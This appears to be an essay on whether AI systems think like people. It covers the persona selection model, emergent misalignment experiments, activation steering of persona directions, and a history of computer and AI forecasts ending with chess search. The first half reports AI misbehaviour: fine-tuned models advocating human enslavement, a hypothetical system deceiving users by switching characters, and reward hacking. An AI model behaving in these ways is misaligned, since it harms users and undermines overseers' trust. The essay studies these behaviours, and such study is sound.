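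*The Persona Selection Model* stresses that the result is still a range of possible characters, and the conversation can make some of them more probable. The theory also allows for a model to learn new skills in post-training, drop out of character, or portray the Assistant badly. The paper recommends predicting what an AI system will do by asking what the Assistant would do. On this view, we can reasonably attribute beliefs and goals to the Assistant, as we do to David, even if we shouldn't attribute them to the network that produces the text.

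If the theory is right, we have a reason to expect artificial minds to resemble ours in aims as well as concepts, since the Assistant's traits come from characters that people wrote about. But the Assistant needn't resemble any one person. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* points out that post-training may assemble it from fragments of many speakers, and could include values that nobody intended. The available characters also include robots and monsters, and a machine that behaved like the AI villains in our stories would be familiar without being much like a person. When researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a phrase about not revealing its secret goal, the model completed the sentence with "making paperclips", a standard example of a dangerous AI's goal. Marks and colleagues find it very unlikely that Claude's post-training encouraged this.

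### What narrow training does to the Assistant

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes the best-known evidence, an experiment by Jan Betley and colleagues. They took well-behaved models, including GPT-4o, and trained them further on answers containing insecure code. The models then behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code, and one advocated enslaving humans. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*.

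The control experiments matter more than the shocking answers because they show that insecure code alone can't explain the malice. Training on secure code didn't produce malice, and neither did training on the same sort of insecure code when the user had requested it for educational purposes. The persona selection model would predict this difference, since a character who supplies insecure code for a lesson is being helpful, while one who inserts it without telling the user probably isn't.

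The theory explains the main result less well than it first seems to. Suppose the table above had made careless and malicious programmers equally likely to write the flaw. Carelessness would then stay nine times as probable as malice however many examples the model saw, and we would expect a sloppy Assistant rather than a cruel one. Many well-meaning programmers do write insecure code. One can reply that the flaws looked deliberate, but nobody had measured the relevant probabilities in advance, so the theory could have fit either outcome.

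Another experiment by Betley and colleagues is harder to explain away. They trained a model to use archaic names for birds, and it began to answer other questions as if it were the nineteenth century, claiming, for instance, that the United States has 38 states. People who use those names are much more likely to have lived then.

The malicious character also doesn't take over completely. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, trained four smaller models on subtly harmful answers about medicine, law or security, then asked each model eight open-ended questions 30 times each. Another model graded between 17% and 35% of the answers as misaligned, compared with less than 1% after training on good answers in the same fields. These results fit a range of possible Assistants better than a single villain, although the percentages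 depend on the small set of questions and the grader's cut-offs.

There is some direct evidence that the characters in pretraining text shape the assistant. Marks and colleagues report that when Tice and colleagues added more descriptions of badly behaved AI to that text, the finished assistant behaved worse, and when they added more descriptions of well-behaved AI, it behaved better.

### Characters inside the network

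At each step of its calculation, a language model's internal activity is a long list of numbers, which we can think of as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Researchers have found directions in this space that correspond to character traits. They can move the point in one of these directions and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

Language models represent many of the Assistant's traits with the same internal directions they use for characters in text, which suggests that post-training did not create the Assistant from nothing. *The Persona Selection Model* describes a direction in Claude Opus 4.5 for holding back one's true thoughts. It is active both when Claude fails to reveal something it knows and when Claude reads about a character who is concealing his feelings. In GPT-4o, the direction with the strongest control over emergent misalignment is also active on quotations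 from morally questionable characters.

Vetter and colleagues tested such directions in their four models. In Google's Gemma 3, they found one that is active when users try to unlock an "evil" version of the assistant. When they added to it in the well-behaved model, 62% of the answers were misaligned, a larger share than after harmful training. When they subtracted along another direction in a misaligned version of Gemma 2, its misaligned answers fell to about 1%. They also tried directions picked at random from those that harmful training had shifted most, and these had almost no effect.

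They then searched a million web documents for the ones that most strongly activated the harmful directions, and found stories about villains and domination, as well as many sarcastic opinion pieces. Training the models on these human-written documents did not reliably make them malicious, and larger amounts mostly made them incoherent. But when another language model rewrote the same material as questions and answers, training on those did produce misaligned answers, up to about 10% of the time.

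So reading about villains during fine-tuning isn't enough. Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may attach an existing persona to the role of assistant, and that text in question-and-answer form does this better than a web page. The wording of the machine-written text might also be responsible, because the experiment didn't separate wording from format. The experiment also doesn't show that documents like these taught the models about villains in the first place. The models' pretraining data isn't public, so the researchers had to search a substitute.

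Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, studied where the Assistant falls among other characters. They asked three models to play 275 roles, from a reviewer to a ghost, and recorded each model's average activity in each role as it answered 240 questions. In all three models, the direction along which the roles differed most ran from fantastical or dramatic characters to reviewers, evaluators and consultants. The ordinary Assistant was almost at the professional end. Along the other main directions, it was somewhere in the middle.

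They also tried the direction in two models that had only been pretrained. They gave each model the opening words "My job is to" and shifted its activity towards the Assistant end. This made the models more likely to continue as a therapist or consultant and less likely to describe a religious purpose. So the direction already represented something like a helpful professional before post-training attached it to an AI.

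This is good evidence that the Assistant develops from human characters, but it doesn't show how much of the model's thinking the character accounts for. When the models gave ordinary answers as the Assistant, the directions that separate characters accounted for only 19% to 34% of the variation in their activity. Much of the rest probably concerns the subject and grammar of the answer. Marks and colleagues also admit that directions left over from pretraining may be easier to interpret than new ones, in which case current methods would exaggerate how much of the model is familiar.

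Post-training doesn't tie models firmly to the Assistant character, either. Lu and colleagues found that models drifted away from it during long conversations about a user's emotional troubles or the nature of AI. When the researchers deliberately pushed one model away from the Assistant and told it that it was an economist, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Another character may well appear when a model drifts from the Assistant, but some of these characters are odd. When pushed further, the models often began to speak like mystics.

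### Errors that no character would make

Language models have said that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, and miscounted the letter *r* in "strawberry". No competent person would make these errors, which is strange if the Assistant is a human-like character. Marks and colleagues answer that a character can't know more than its author. If a character in a novel says that water boils at 50°C, the author may have wanted the character to be wrong or may not have known any better, but is still writing a character either way. Marks and colleagues think the models' errors are usually of the second kind, in which the network fails to portray a competent Assistant because it can't do the task itself.

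Marks and colleagues explain self-contradiction in a similar way. When someone asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 3 + 5 = 8, it correctly answered yes in its chain of thought, but began its reply with no, then corrected itself and apologised. They suggest that the model had learned two incompatible things about the Assistant: that it knows arithmetic, and that it says no to simple yes-or-no questions about sums, perhaps because they look like trick questions. A human actor given inconsistent stage directions might behave just as strangely.

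Both answers are plausible, but they narrow the theory. It now predicts human-like intentions, but not the methods or many of the errors, which depend on a network that needn't work as a person does. The answers could also make the theory too easy to defend, if human-like behaviour counts as evidence for it and any other behaviour counts as a fault in the portrayal. One way to test the explanation is to see whether the strange errors disappear as networks get better at the tasks. If an error continued after the network could plainly do the task, lack of ability wouldn't explain it.

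The human-like mistakes are in some ways better evidence, because developers had no reason to train them in. A Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. While playing Pokémon, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes wrote as if it were panicking, and its decisions got worse when it did. Anthropic concludes in its shorter account, *The persona selection model*, that human-like behaviour "appears to be the default". This claim is about assistants built by current methods, and the longer paper expresses much less certainty about how long it will hold.

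### Who is in control?

Even if the Assistant's aims are human-like, something else in the network may also have aims, and we could then be wrong about what the whole system will do. At one extreme, some people picture the network as a *shoggoth*, a tentacled monster from horror fiction, that wears the friendly Assistant as a mask and might take it off. At the other extreme is the view that the network has no aims of its own and runs the Assistant as an operating system might run a simulation with a person in it.

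Marks and colleagues don't know which picture is closer to the truth, and one of their experiments shows why it is hard to tell. They wrote a user's message about a coin toss in which heads meant a harmless calculation about dice and tails meant a program for poisoning a city's water. They stopped the message just before the result and let Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue it. The model wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across many versions of the test, the same model before post-training usually gave the two results about equal probability.

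The Assistant's preferences seem to have affected the text even when the Assistant wasn't supposed to be speaking. The network may have acquired matching preferences of its own, or training the Assistant may have made its traits more common in everything the network writes. The experiment is evidence against the strictest version of the operating system view, in which the network only predicts text, but it doesn't show that an alien agent is hidden behind the Assistant.

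An aim could also belong to the system without belonging to any character. Marks and colleagues imagine a model that can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train the model to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to make Alice lie, or it could learn to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Bob would be telling the truth when he said he knew nothing about them, so checking each character's honesty would find nothing wrong, even though the system as a whole deceives the user.

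There are two reasons to expect most of the agency to stay with the characters the model simulates. First, post-training may mainly bring out abilities the model already has. Second, a model that can already simulate people pursuing goals can easily use that ability to behave like a helpful person, so training is more likely to adapt it than to build a new one. Marks and colleagues compare this to evolution, which turned the same bones into the forelimbs of many animals.

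The comparison also suggests how the likeness could fade. A whale's flipper has the same basic bones as a human arm, but it is adapted for swimming and can't throw. Similarly, enough training might turn a model's human-like persona into something that no longer resembles anyone in the training text.

### When further training changes the character

Pachocki doubts that a model's likeness to people will survive enough further training. This doubt applies directly to the persona selection model, which he names as an example. He thinks recent cybersecurity incidents involving another company's model probably showed the model bending well-meaning thoughts to suit its goal.

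His doubt is a serious objection to relying on a good persona for safety, but it is less clearly an objection to the idea that AI may come to resemble us. Training could turn the Assistant into a worse character, one who makes excuses and cuts corners. The persona selection model predicts this if the rewarded behaviour is what such a character would do. Training could instead build up strategies that don't belong to any character, and only that would make the system alien.

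*How does Reinforcement Learning Affect Models* argues that strong reinforcement learning leads to reasoning that isn't human-like. If training only made a model more like one human character and less like another, its reasoning should stay broadly human-like. But a model can get high scores without reasoning like a human. Weak reinforcement learning might therefore look like selecting a persona, while strong reinforcement learning goes beyond that, though nobody knows at what point the change would happen.

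Another critic, in *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* (ASI is artificial superintelligence), thinks that models trained to reason at length already do something other than simulate a persona, because they outperform larger models without that training. The performance alone doesn't show this, since people also do better with time to think and paper to write on, without becoming someone else. The same critic concedes that Claude has kept a somewhat similar persona through this kind of training.

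Both sides may be partly right about the same system. Owain Evans, one of the researchers who discovered emergent misalignment, guesses that most sophisticated agency in today's models works through personas, according to Qureshi's summary of a podcast episode with him. But he thinks *reward hacking*, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, may be a sign of some motivation that isn't fully part of the Assistant.

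Agency without a persona is possible, because networks have learned to play chess and Go from nothing but the results of their own games. Marks and colleagues accept this, and expect that much more post-training would give models more opportunity to develop such agency. Developers greatly increased post-training during 2025, but Marks and colleagues had the impression that the persona selection model predicted assistants' behaviour as well as before. They offer this as an intuition, not a measurement, and also find it plausible that the persona selection model will become much less useful.

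## The record of predictions about computers

Whether AI assistants will keep their human-like characters through much heavier training is a question about machines that don't exist yet. People have made predictions about future computers since the 1840s, when the only general-purpose computer was a design on paper. We can now check many of those predictions, and a few of the most famous wrong ones are misquotations.

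### How many computers, and what for

In 1950, Lord Bowden, who had just joined a firm that was building a computer to sell, went to see Douglas Hartree, a mathematical physicist at Cambridge. Few people in Britain knew more about calculating machines than Hartree. According to Bowden, Hartree thought the three machines then under construction in Cambridge, Teddington and Manchester could do all the calculations the country would ever need. Landau (2008), in *Three digital computers*, transcribes part of a 1969 lecture in which Bowden recalled this opinion.

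The number of machines varies between accounts. The LEO Computers Society's *Douglas Hartree* adds one in Scotland, making four, and *Resurrection*, the journal of the Computer Conservation Society, also gives four. But Hartree almost certainly said something like this, because according to Bowden he told the story against himself for the rest of his life.

Hartree seems to have estimated how many machines it would take to do the calculations that people like him already wanted. His estimate was probably sensible for that purpose, but once calculation became cheap, people used it for work that nobody had thought of as calculation. An early example was LEO, a computer that the catering company Lyons based on the Cambridge machine and used to run its business.

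Howard Aiken designed the Harvard Mark I, an electromechanical computer that Harvard and IBM unveiled in 1944. People often quote him as saying that a handful of computers would be enough for the United States, or for the whole world. Cohen (1998), in *Howard Aiken on the number of computers needed for the nation*, found documents showing that Aiken once said one or two would be enough, but he was talking about one special kind of use. Cohen concludes that the remark was less wrong than it seems.

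Aiken was also wrong about how much different computers would have in common. He said in 1956 that if the basic logic of a machine for solving differential equations turned out to be the same as that of a machine for making out a department store's bills, he would regard it as "the most amazing coincidence that I have ever encountered". *Bessie*, a chapter on the Mark I in a history called *Reckoners*, helps explain why he thought this. Aiken became interested in computers while writing his doctoral thesis, because he could solve his equations only by adding up the areas of enormous numbers of narrow strips. He wanted a machine that could hold 23-digit numbers, since quantities in physics can be very large or very small. Office machines held eight to ten digits, two after the decimal point, because that was enough for dollars and cents.

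A general-purpose computer can handle these different problems by running different programs, as Turing had explained in 1950. Aiken saw that the problems were different and inferred that the machines would have to be different too. IBM still sold separate lines of scientific and business computers when he spoke, but in 1964 it announced the System/360, which did both jobs.

The best-known prediction about computers, "I think there is a world market for about five computers", is attributed to Thomas Watson of IBM in 1943, but there is no good evidence that he said it. Shapiro reports in *Our Daily Bleg* that the earliest record found for *The Yale Book of Quotations*, which he edits, is in a 1981 collection of mistaken predictions. The IEEE Computer Society also marks the quotation as probably apocryphal, and people disagree about whether the speaker was Watson or his son and successor, also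 named Thomas. IBM traces the story to a shareholders' meeting on 28 April 1953, where the younger Watson said the company had shown its plans for one model, the 701, to about 20 organisations. It had expected five orders and got 18.

If IBM's explanation is right, the story of a man who foresaw almost no demand for computers began as a report of unexpectedly high demand. The misquotation does fit opinion at the time. According to History of Computer Communications' *The Entrance of IBM*, *Business Week* reported in 1963 that the prevailing opinion in 1950 had been that eight or ten "electronic brains" would satisfy everyone. A later, documented forecast by IBM itself was also too low. The company predicted that it would sell 50 of its model 650, but it built nearly 2,000, almost 40 times as many, according to the Computer History Museum.

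### What kind of thing a computer is

In her 1843 notes on Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, Ada Lovelace wrote that the Engine had no pretensions to originate anything, and could do whatever we know how to order it to perform. She also thought it might work on things other than numbers, and might compose elaborate music if someone could express the relations between musical notes in a suitable form.

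Lovelace's guess about music was right about the nature of computers, a century before anyone built one. Her remark that the machine could not originate anything, and could do only what we know how to order it to do, is harder to judge. It was true of the machine she was describing, but people have since applied it to all computers. Language models can write a decent sonnet although nobody chose their method, so in one sense they do things we don't know how to order. A defender could answer that whatever a model writes still follows from its training procedure and the text that people supplied. No machine could refute this version of the claim, and something similar may be true of people. Turing replied that nobody can be sure their own original work didn't grow from what others taught them.

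In the 1940s, newspapers and books made the opposite mistake by calling the first computers "giant brains" or "electronic brains". Hartree objected in a 1946 letter to *The Times* that people had to do all the thinking for the machine in advance. He was right about those machines. The Mark I carried out a list of arithmetic operations that someone had punched into a paper tape. It was better than people at arithmetic, which they find tiring and difficult, but it could do very little else.

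Computer scientists were divided over how close computers were to thinking. Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, tracked down many old statements in their original context, including one that Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, made to a panel in 1961. Shannon said a friend had drawn a chart of computer scientists, with those who saw computers as glorified slide rules at one end and those who thought computers were already close to thinking at the other. The friend had placed Shannon slightly towards the thinking end.

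Shannon saw very little similarity between how computers and brains worked. One wrong connection would usually make a computer fail, but a brain could cope with many faulty parts. Computers mostly did one small operation at a time, while much of the brain was active at once. He suspected that machines good at recognising patterns or translating languages would need a different organisation, in which no single component had a simple job and groups of components did the work together.

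This is a good description of the neural networks that now do those tasks, and one of the best predictions about the nature of thinking machines. In Marr's terms, Shannon was roughly right about the method but not about the physical parts. He thought a new type of computer might be necessary, but today's networks run on ordinary digital chips, in which each transistor still has a simple, exact job. He was also right, writing in 1963, not to expect spectacular results from simulated nerve cells within a decade or two.

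### The four forecasts of 1957

Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, were much bolder. Simon gave an after-dinner talk to the Operations Research Society of America on 14 November 1957, and he and Newell published it as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958). He said that there were now machines that think, learn and create, and made four predictions for the next ten years.

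Simon acknowledged that he had few examples. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) quotes his list, which included a program that had learned to tell an O from an A, one that played a fair game of checkers, and one that designed small electric motors. The most important was his and Newell's Logic Theorist, which looked for proofs in logic using rules of thumb, such as comparing its current result with the goal and choosing steps that reduced the difference. Simon and Newell thought people solved problems the same way.

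In 1957, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, unless the rules barred it from competing. It took 40 years, if we count Deep Blue's defeat of Garry Kasparov in 1997.

They also expected a computer to discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem, but none had by 1967. The Logic Theorist mostly found proofs of theorems that people had already proved. A plausible first success came in 1996, when a program by William McCune proved a conjecture in algebra that mathematicians had been unable to prove since the 1930s. But a person had proposed the conjecture, so the program did not discover the theorem.

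The third prediction was that critics would accept a computer's music as having considerable aesthetic value. Simon mentioned that a computer at the University of Illinois was already composing, and that a competent judge had found the result interesting. The prediction is too vague to tell us much about how good Simon and Newell were at forecasting. It had nearly come true before Simon made it if one competent judge is enough, but if it takes a concert audience, it may not have come true until the 1990s, when listeners mistook pieces by David Cope's program for real Bach.

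Simon and Newell's fourth prediction has the most to do with how machines think. They expected most theories in psychology to take the form of computer programs, or of statements about what such programs are like. This only makes sense if a person thinking and a program running are the same sort of process. Gigerenzer and Goldstein, in *Herbert Simon on mind as computer*, describe how the mathematician Richard Bellman attacked the talk, calling it irresponsible to say that machines think, learn and create without carefully explaining what these words mean for a machine. Simon and Newell replied that they were using the words in exactly the same sense as when we apply them to people.

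By 1967, psychologists had not done what Simon and Newell expected. Gigerenzer and Goldstein read the annual reports of Harvard's Center for Cognitive Studies, which should have been among the first to adopt the idea, and found that it was still running no simulations of thinking in 1969. The Center had a computer that ran for about 83 hours in an average week, but the staff spent 56 of those hours on debugging and maintenance. At Simon's own university, there was money for computer simulation from about 1961, but most of the younger psychologists avoided it. Programs became a common form of theory only in the late 1970s, when psychologists started to have personal computers in their laboratories.

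The prediction was wrong about the date by ten years or more, but right about where much of the study of thinking would go. Most theories in psychology probably never took this form. A theory of why teenagers conform to their friends, for instance, is rarely a program. The second half of the prediction is also loose enough to include almost any theory that treats the mind as processing information.

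Gigerenzer and Goldstein argue that psychologists came to see the mind as a computer partly because they used computers every day. Simon learned to program a computer in the summer of 1954, and later that summer began to think of people as systems that manipulate symbols. He later wrote that because computers do things one after another, it was natural to suppose that people do too, and he built this assumption into a program that modelled how people memorise. Researchers put this likeness into the theory themselves rather than learning it from studying people, so the success of computer models doesn't show that people and computers think alike.

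Simon agreed with much of this account, though he pointed out that people got the idea from the computer only if they had already been wondering how to describe human beings as information processors. Simon and Newell also tested their theories by asking people to think aloud while solving problems, then comparing their steps with a program's. A program that took quite different steps would have been a bad theory of what those people were doing. A match is evidence that the program and the people used the same method, but only for the tasks and people tested.

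In *citation needed for your prediction about chess*, a 1998 email exchange with Rapaport about the talk, Simon called the four predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said that he would make them again for the same reasons. He didn't explain how he was scoring them. They did quite well on direction, but none of them clearly came true within the ten years.

The 1958 *Letter to the Editor—On “Heuristic Problem Solving,” by Simon and Newell* gives the ironic advice that anyone who wants honour as a prophet should never make negative predictions. A single machine can disprove the claim that machines will never do something, but nothing can disprove the claim that they will do it if people forget that the prediction had a date.

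### When machines would match people

Turing made his most famous forecast in 1950. He thought that in about 50 years, computers with a storage capacity of about a billion bits would be able to play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of correctly picking out the human after five minutes of questioning.

Turing was right about the hardware, since by 2000 a good home computer had about a billion bits of working memory. But no program then came close to playing the imitation game well enough to meet his standard. In 2014 a program that posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy fooled 10 out of 30 judges. The judges were therefore right 67% of the time, which would just meet Turing's standard. The pose helped a great deal because it excused the program's poor English and gaps in knowledge.

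Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran a more careful test in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). Students and paid online volunteers exchanged messages with a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then decided which was which. In some conditions, the researchers had told the language model to act like a young, introverted person who was fond of internet slang.

| System | Interrogators who took it for the human | Interrogators who were right | Meets Turing's forecast? |
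|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, playing a character | 73% | 27% | Yes |
| Llama 3.1, playing a character | 56% | 44% | Yes |
| Llama 3.1, no character | 38% | 62% | Yes |
| GPT-4.5, no character | 36% | 64% | Yes |
| ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s | 23% | 77% | No |
| GPT-4o, no character | 21% | 79% | No |

Turing's forecast came true about 25 years late, or 14 if we count the chatbot that posed as a Ukrainian boy. He underestimated how much storage the task would take. The version of Llama 3.1 in the experiment has 405 billion weights, which at 16 bits each need about 6,500 times as much storage as he allowed for.

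The table also shows that the game reveals little about how a machine thinks. ELIZA, which matched patterns in the interrogator's sentences and turned them into questions, did slightly better than GPT-4o. GPT-4.5 passed for the human twice as often when it was told to play a character, though its weights were the same.

Turing regarded the five-minute game as a modest goal. In a 1952 BBC radio discussion, a colleague suggested that it would be a long time before a machine had any chance if no questions were barred. Turing said he thought it would take at least 100 years.

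Muehlhauser collects several forecasts by I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Turing during the war, of a machine at least as intelligent as we are. In 1959 Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, if anyone managed it within a century. That put it between 1972 and 1989. This machine could then design a better one, starting what he called an "explosion". In 1962 his guess was 1978. By 1970 it was about 1994, give or take ten years, which was about 15 years later than the central date of 1979 he had given 11 years before.

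Good also thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. He expected a baby to be similar but cost many times more, and a baby Newton, which people could then educate, to cost only a little extra. Engineers instead built machines that could explain Newton's laws without first building one that could live as a lizard does. Good's mistake about the order is more relevant to how machines think than his mistake about the date, because he had assumed that an artificial mind would have to develop in roughly the order ours did.

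In his most quoted sentence, from 1960, Simon wrote that within 20 years machines would be capable of "doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser points out that the rest of the passage makes it less clear that Simon was predicting human-level AI. Simon went on to say that people would keep their greatest comparative advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment, dealing with others face to face, and solving some kinds of unfamiliar problems.

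The context matters, but it doesn't make Simon's prediction correct. Comparative advantage is about where people do *relatively* best. If a machine is ten times as good as you at accounts and twice as good at digging, it is better at both, but you still have a comparative advantage in digging. So Simon could consistently hold that machines would be technically able to do everything and that people would still have jobs. Machines were not able to do everything by 1980, or for long afterwards, but his less famous list of the work that people would keep was a good forecast for 1980.

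Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, said in 1961 that machines might surpass us in general intelligence within our lifetime. In 1967 he wrote that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. If a generation is 25 or 30 years, he was wrong. His most quoted prediction comes from a 1970 *Life* magazine article by Brad Darrach, in which Minsky says that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person will exist in three to eight years.

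Muehlhauser gives several reasons for doubting that Minsky said this:

- Minsky denied it as soon as he saw it in print, and in an interview published in 1997 he said that Darrach had made it up.
- Bert Raphael, who had spent a lot of time with Darrach, said the article contained invented quotations and described the robot Shakey doing things that Darrach never saw it do.
- The article misspells Shakey's name, calls Alan Turing "Ronald", and claims that the robot could explore the moon by itself for months. In fact it could barely manage a straight corridor.

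Minsky later said that at the time he had shared the view of his colleague John McCarthy, who thought an intelligent machine might take anywhere from four to 400 years. He may have remembered it that way, but the earliest record Muehlhauser found of Minsky endorsing this range is from 1981, after the early hopes had failed. The case against Minsky doesn't depend on the disputed quotation, because what he certainly wrote in 1967 is optimistic enough to support it.

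Some people doubted the optimists even at the time. During the 1961 panel, Minsky said it was possible, though he doubted it, that an IBM 704 with more memory could be as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas. A smartphone from 2015 is about 2.9 million times faster than an IBM 704. He also offered to bet that the machine could eventually read handwriting faster than people do. John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs who said he was no expert on computers, asked how long he would have to wait and whether he would live that long.

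### What happens if we count everyone

Famous quotations are a poor sample of what people thought. Suppose that out of 100 forecasts, 40 gave dates that were much too early, 40 gave dates that were much too late and 20 were about right. Writers quote half of the forecasts that were too early, because they are funny, but only one in 20 of the rest. We would then read 20 forecasts that were too early, two that were too late and one that was right. About 87% of the forecasts we saw would be too optimistic, even though the forecasters had no tendency to be optimistic.

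The sample of predictions can be biased even before anyone chooses which ones to quote. Muehlhauser notes that most early papers in the field gave no dates for human-level AI, and researchers who expected slow progress may have had less reason to write about it. Good forecasts also tend to be forgotten. In 1960, the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider predicted a period in which people would set the goals, propose the hypotheses and judge the results, while computers did the routine work in between. He thought this period might last 15 years, but said it could be ten or 500. His prediction describes how most scientists have used computers ever since, but hardly anyone quotes it.

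A survey avoids some of these problems because it includes people who wouldn't have volunteered a forecast. The earliest one Muehlhauser found is from 1972. In it, 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field said when they expected computers to have adult human-level intelligence.

| Expected wait | Date | Share of respondents |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years or less | By 1992 | 27% |
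| 20 to 50 years | 1992 to 2022 | 32% |
| More than 50 years | After 2022 | 42% |

(The shares add up to 101% because of rounding.) The first group was clearly wrong. The second probably was too, though ChatGPT came out in the last weeks of 2022 and people have argued ever since about what "human-level" means. The largest group chose the longest wait available. The quotations from Simon and Minsky alone would suggest that far more than 27% expected success within 20 years. But the survey came near the end of the optimistic period, so it may not show what the same people would have said in 1960. It also didn't measure how confident they were.

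In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analyzed 95 published predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. The predictions differed by many decades. The most common was 15 to 25 years from the time of writing. Experts were as likely as non-experts to give this answer, and the two groups' predictions were similar overall. The predictions that had not yet been tested closely resembled those that had already failed.

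Armstrong and Sotala also tested a popular theory about why people choose the dates they do. Kevin Kelly proposed that people tend to predict a wonderful technology will arrive just in time for them to enjoy it. He called this the Maes-Garreau law, after the computer scientist Pattie Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau. If it holds, a 30-year-old who expects to live to 80 should favour dates a little under 50 years away, and a 60-year-old with the same expectation should favour dates a little under 20 years away. They compared the predicted dates with the forecasters' life expectancies and found no such pattern. A forecaster's hope of living to see AI might still affect the date, but it didn't produce the cluster at 15 to 25 years.

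Muehlhauser examined a later version of the database, with 65 individual forecasts, and found that about 70% came from three groups. Five were by the earliest AI scientists, 18 were by futurists who had got to know one another in the 1990s, largely through two mailing lists, and 23 came from a single series of interviews in 2011 and 2012. The database began as a project for an institute that one of those futurists had co-founded, and the institute's website had published most of the interviews. Researchers with different contacts might therefore have collected different forecasts.

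This weakens the statistics considerably. If 18 people have been discussing the same arguments for years and all say 2030, we have learned less than if 18 strangers had said it. The collection also contains only three forecasts by individuals from between 1971 and 1992, all based on trends in computing power. Businesses were spending heavily on AI in the 1980s, but Muehlhauser thinks the excitement was mainly about programs for narrow jobs, such as one that configured orders for new computers and saved its owner an estimated $40 million a year. So experts have not been predicting every year since the 1950s that human-level AI is 20 years away.

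The finding that experts did no better than others also applies only to predictions of when human-level AI will arrive. Experts may still know more than the public about what machines will be able to do next year, or about how they will do it.

### Forecasts that were too slow

Forecasts of AI from the 2020s have often underestimated progress instead. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt arranged for professional forecasters to predict how well AI systems would do on MATH, a set of competition problems for school students. The best system at the time solved about 7% of them. The forecasters expected 13% by June 2022 and 52% by June 2025. The actual figure in June 2022 was 50%, so almost four years of expected progress took one year.

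The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, ran a much larger tournament in 2022. It included AI specialists and *superforecasters*, people with excellent records on questions about politics and economics. When the institute checked the results in 2025, it found that both groups had underestimated AI, giving low probabilities to the scores that AI systems reached on three well-known tests. Companies also announced in July 2025 that their systems had reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The specialists had given this an 8.6% chance by then, and the superforecasters 2.3%.

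One surprise of this size doesn't prove that a forecaster is bad, since events given an 8.6% chance should happen about one time in 12. The errors on the different tests were all in the same direction, but they probably had a common cause, so we shouldn't count them as independent failures. The superforecasters did worse than the specialists on these questions, which is a reason not to rely on a forecaster's good record in other subjects.

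Apart from their direction, these forecasts differ from those of Simon and Minsky in that they gave probabilities, set dates a few years away, and concerned tests that anyone could mark. We can therefore score them much more fairly than a claim that a problem will be "substantially solved", but they cover much less. A forecaster could have been exactly right about the Olympiad without having any idea whether the machine would find its proofs as a gifted teenager does.

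## Chess and Go as a test of predictions about machine thought

Several people predicted early on how a machine would have to think to play chess well. In 1958 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote that anyone who devised a successful chess machine "would seem to have penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". In a history quoted by Muehlhauser, Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck write that the young AI researchers of the 1950s and 1960s believed a few great principles underlay all intelligent behaviour, and that they could isolate these in chess as easily as anywhere else. With hindsight, Feigenbaum and McCorduck point out that many brilliant chess players are otherwise unexceptional.

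Douglas Hofstadter guessed in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) that no program that only played chess would ever be able to beat everyone. He thought a program that could beat everyone would have general intelligence, and might turn down a game because it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry.

Newell, Shaw and Simon were writing about programs that chose moves somewhat as people do. Their own program had goals, such as keeping the king safe, and considered moves that served them. If a program like that had become world champion, its success would have been good evidence for their view. But their claim covers any successful chess machine, so it also requires that no very different method would work. Claude Shannon had already described a very different method in 1950.

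### Searching a tree of moves

The possible moves in a chess game branch like a tree, because each move allows many replies. Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, assumed about 30 legal moves in a typical position. One move by each player then gives 30 × 30 = 900 possibilities, which he rounded to 1,000. If a game lasts 40 moves by each player, there are about 1,000<sup>40</sup>, or 10<sup>120</sup>, ways it could go. Shannon wrote that a machine examining one of them every microsecond would need over 10<sup>90</sup> years to choose its first move, though his own numbers give more than 10<sup>106</sup> years.

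A chess machine has to stop looking ahead after a few moves and estimate who is winning. Shannon suggested a formula for this, called an evaluation function. It gives a queen 9 points, a rook 5, a bishop or knight 3 and a pawn 1, subtracts half a point for each weakness such as a doubled pawn, and adds a tenth of a point for each legal move available. If White has an extra rook and six more legal moves, and Black has an extra knight and pawn, White is ahead by 5 + 0.6 − 3 − 1 = 1.6 points.

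The machine works backwards from these estimates. In Shannon's example, White has three possible moves and Black has three replies to each. The machine scores each White move by Black's best reply, which is the one with the lowest score for White. White's three moves are then worth +1, −7 and −6, so the machine plays the one worth +1, even if another move could lead to a higher score against a careless opponent. The same procedure works for any number of moves.

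Shannon distinguished two ways for a chess program to choose which moves to examine. A *type A* program examines every possible move to a fixed depth, while a *type B* program examines only a few promising moves but follows them until the position is calm. He expected type A to be slow and weak. Three moves by each player give about a billion positions, so even if the machine evaluated each one in a microsecond, it would take more than 16 minutes per move. It might also stop searching at a bad moment, for example just after White has captured a queen and just before Black captures one back.

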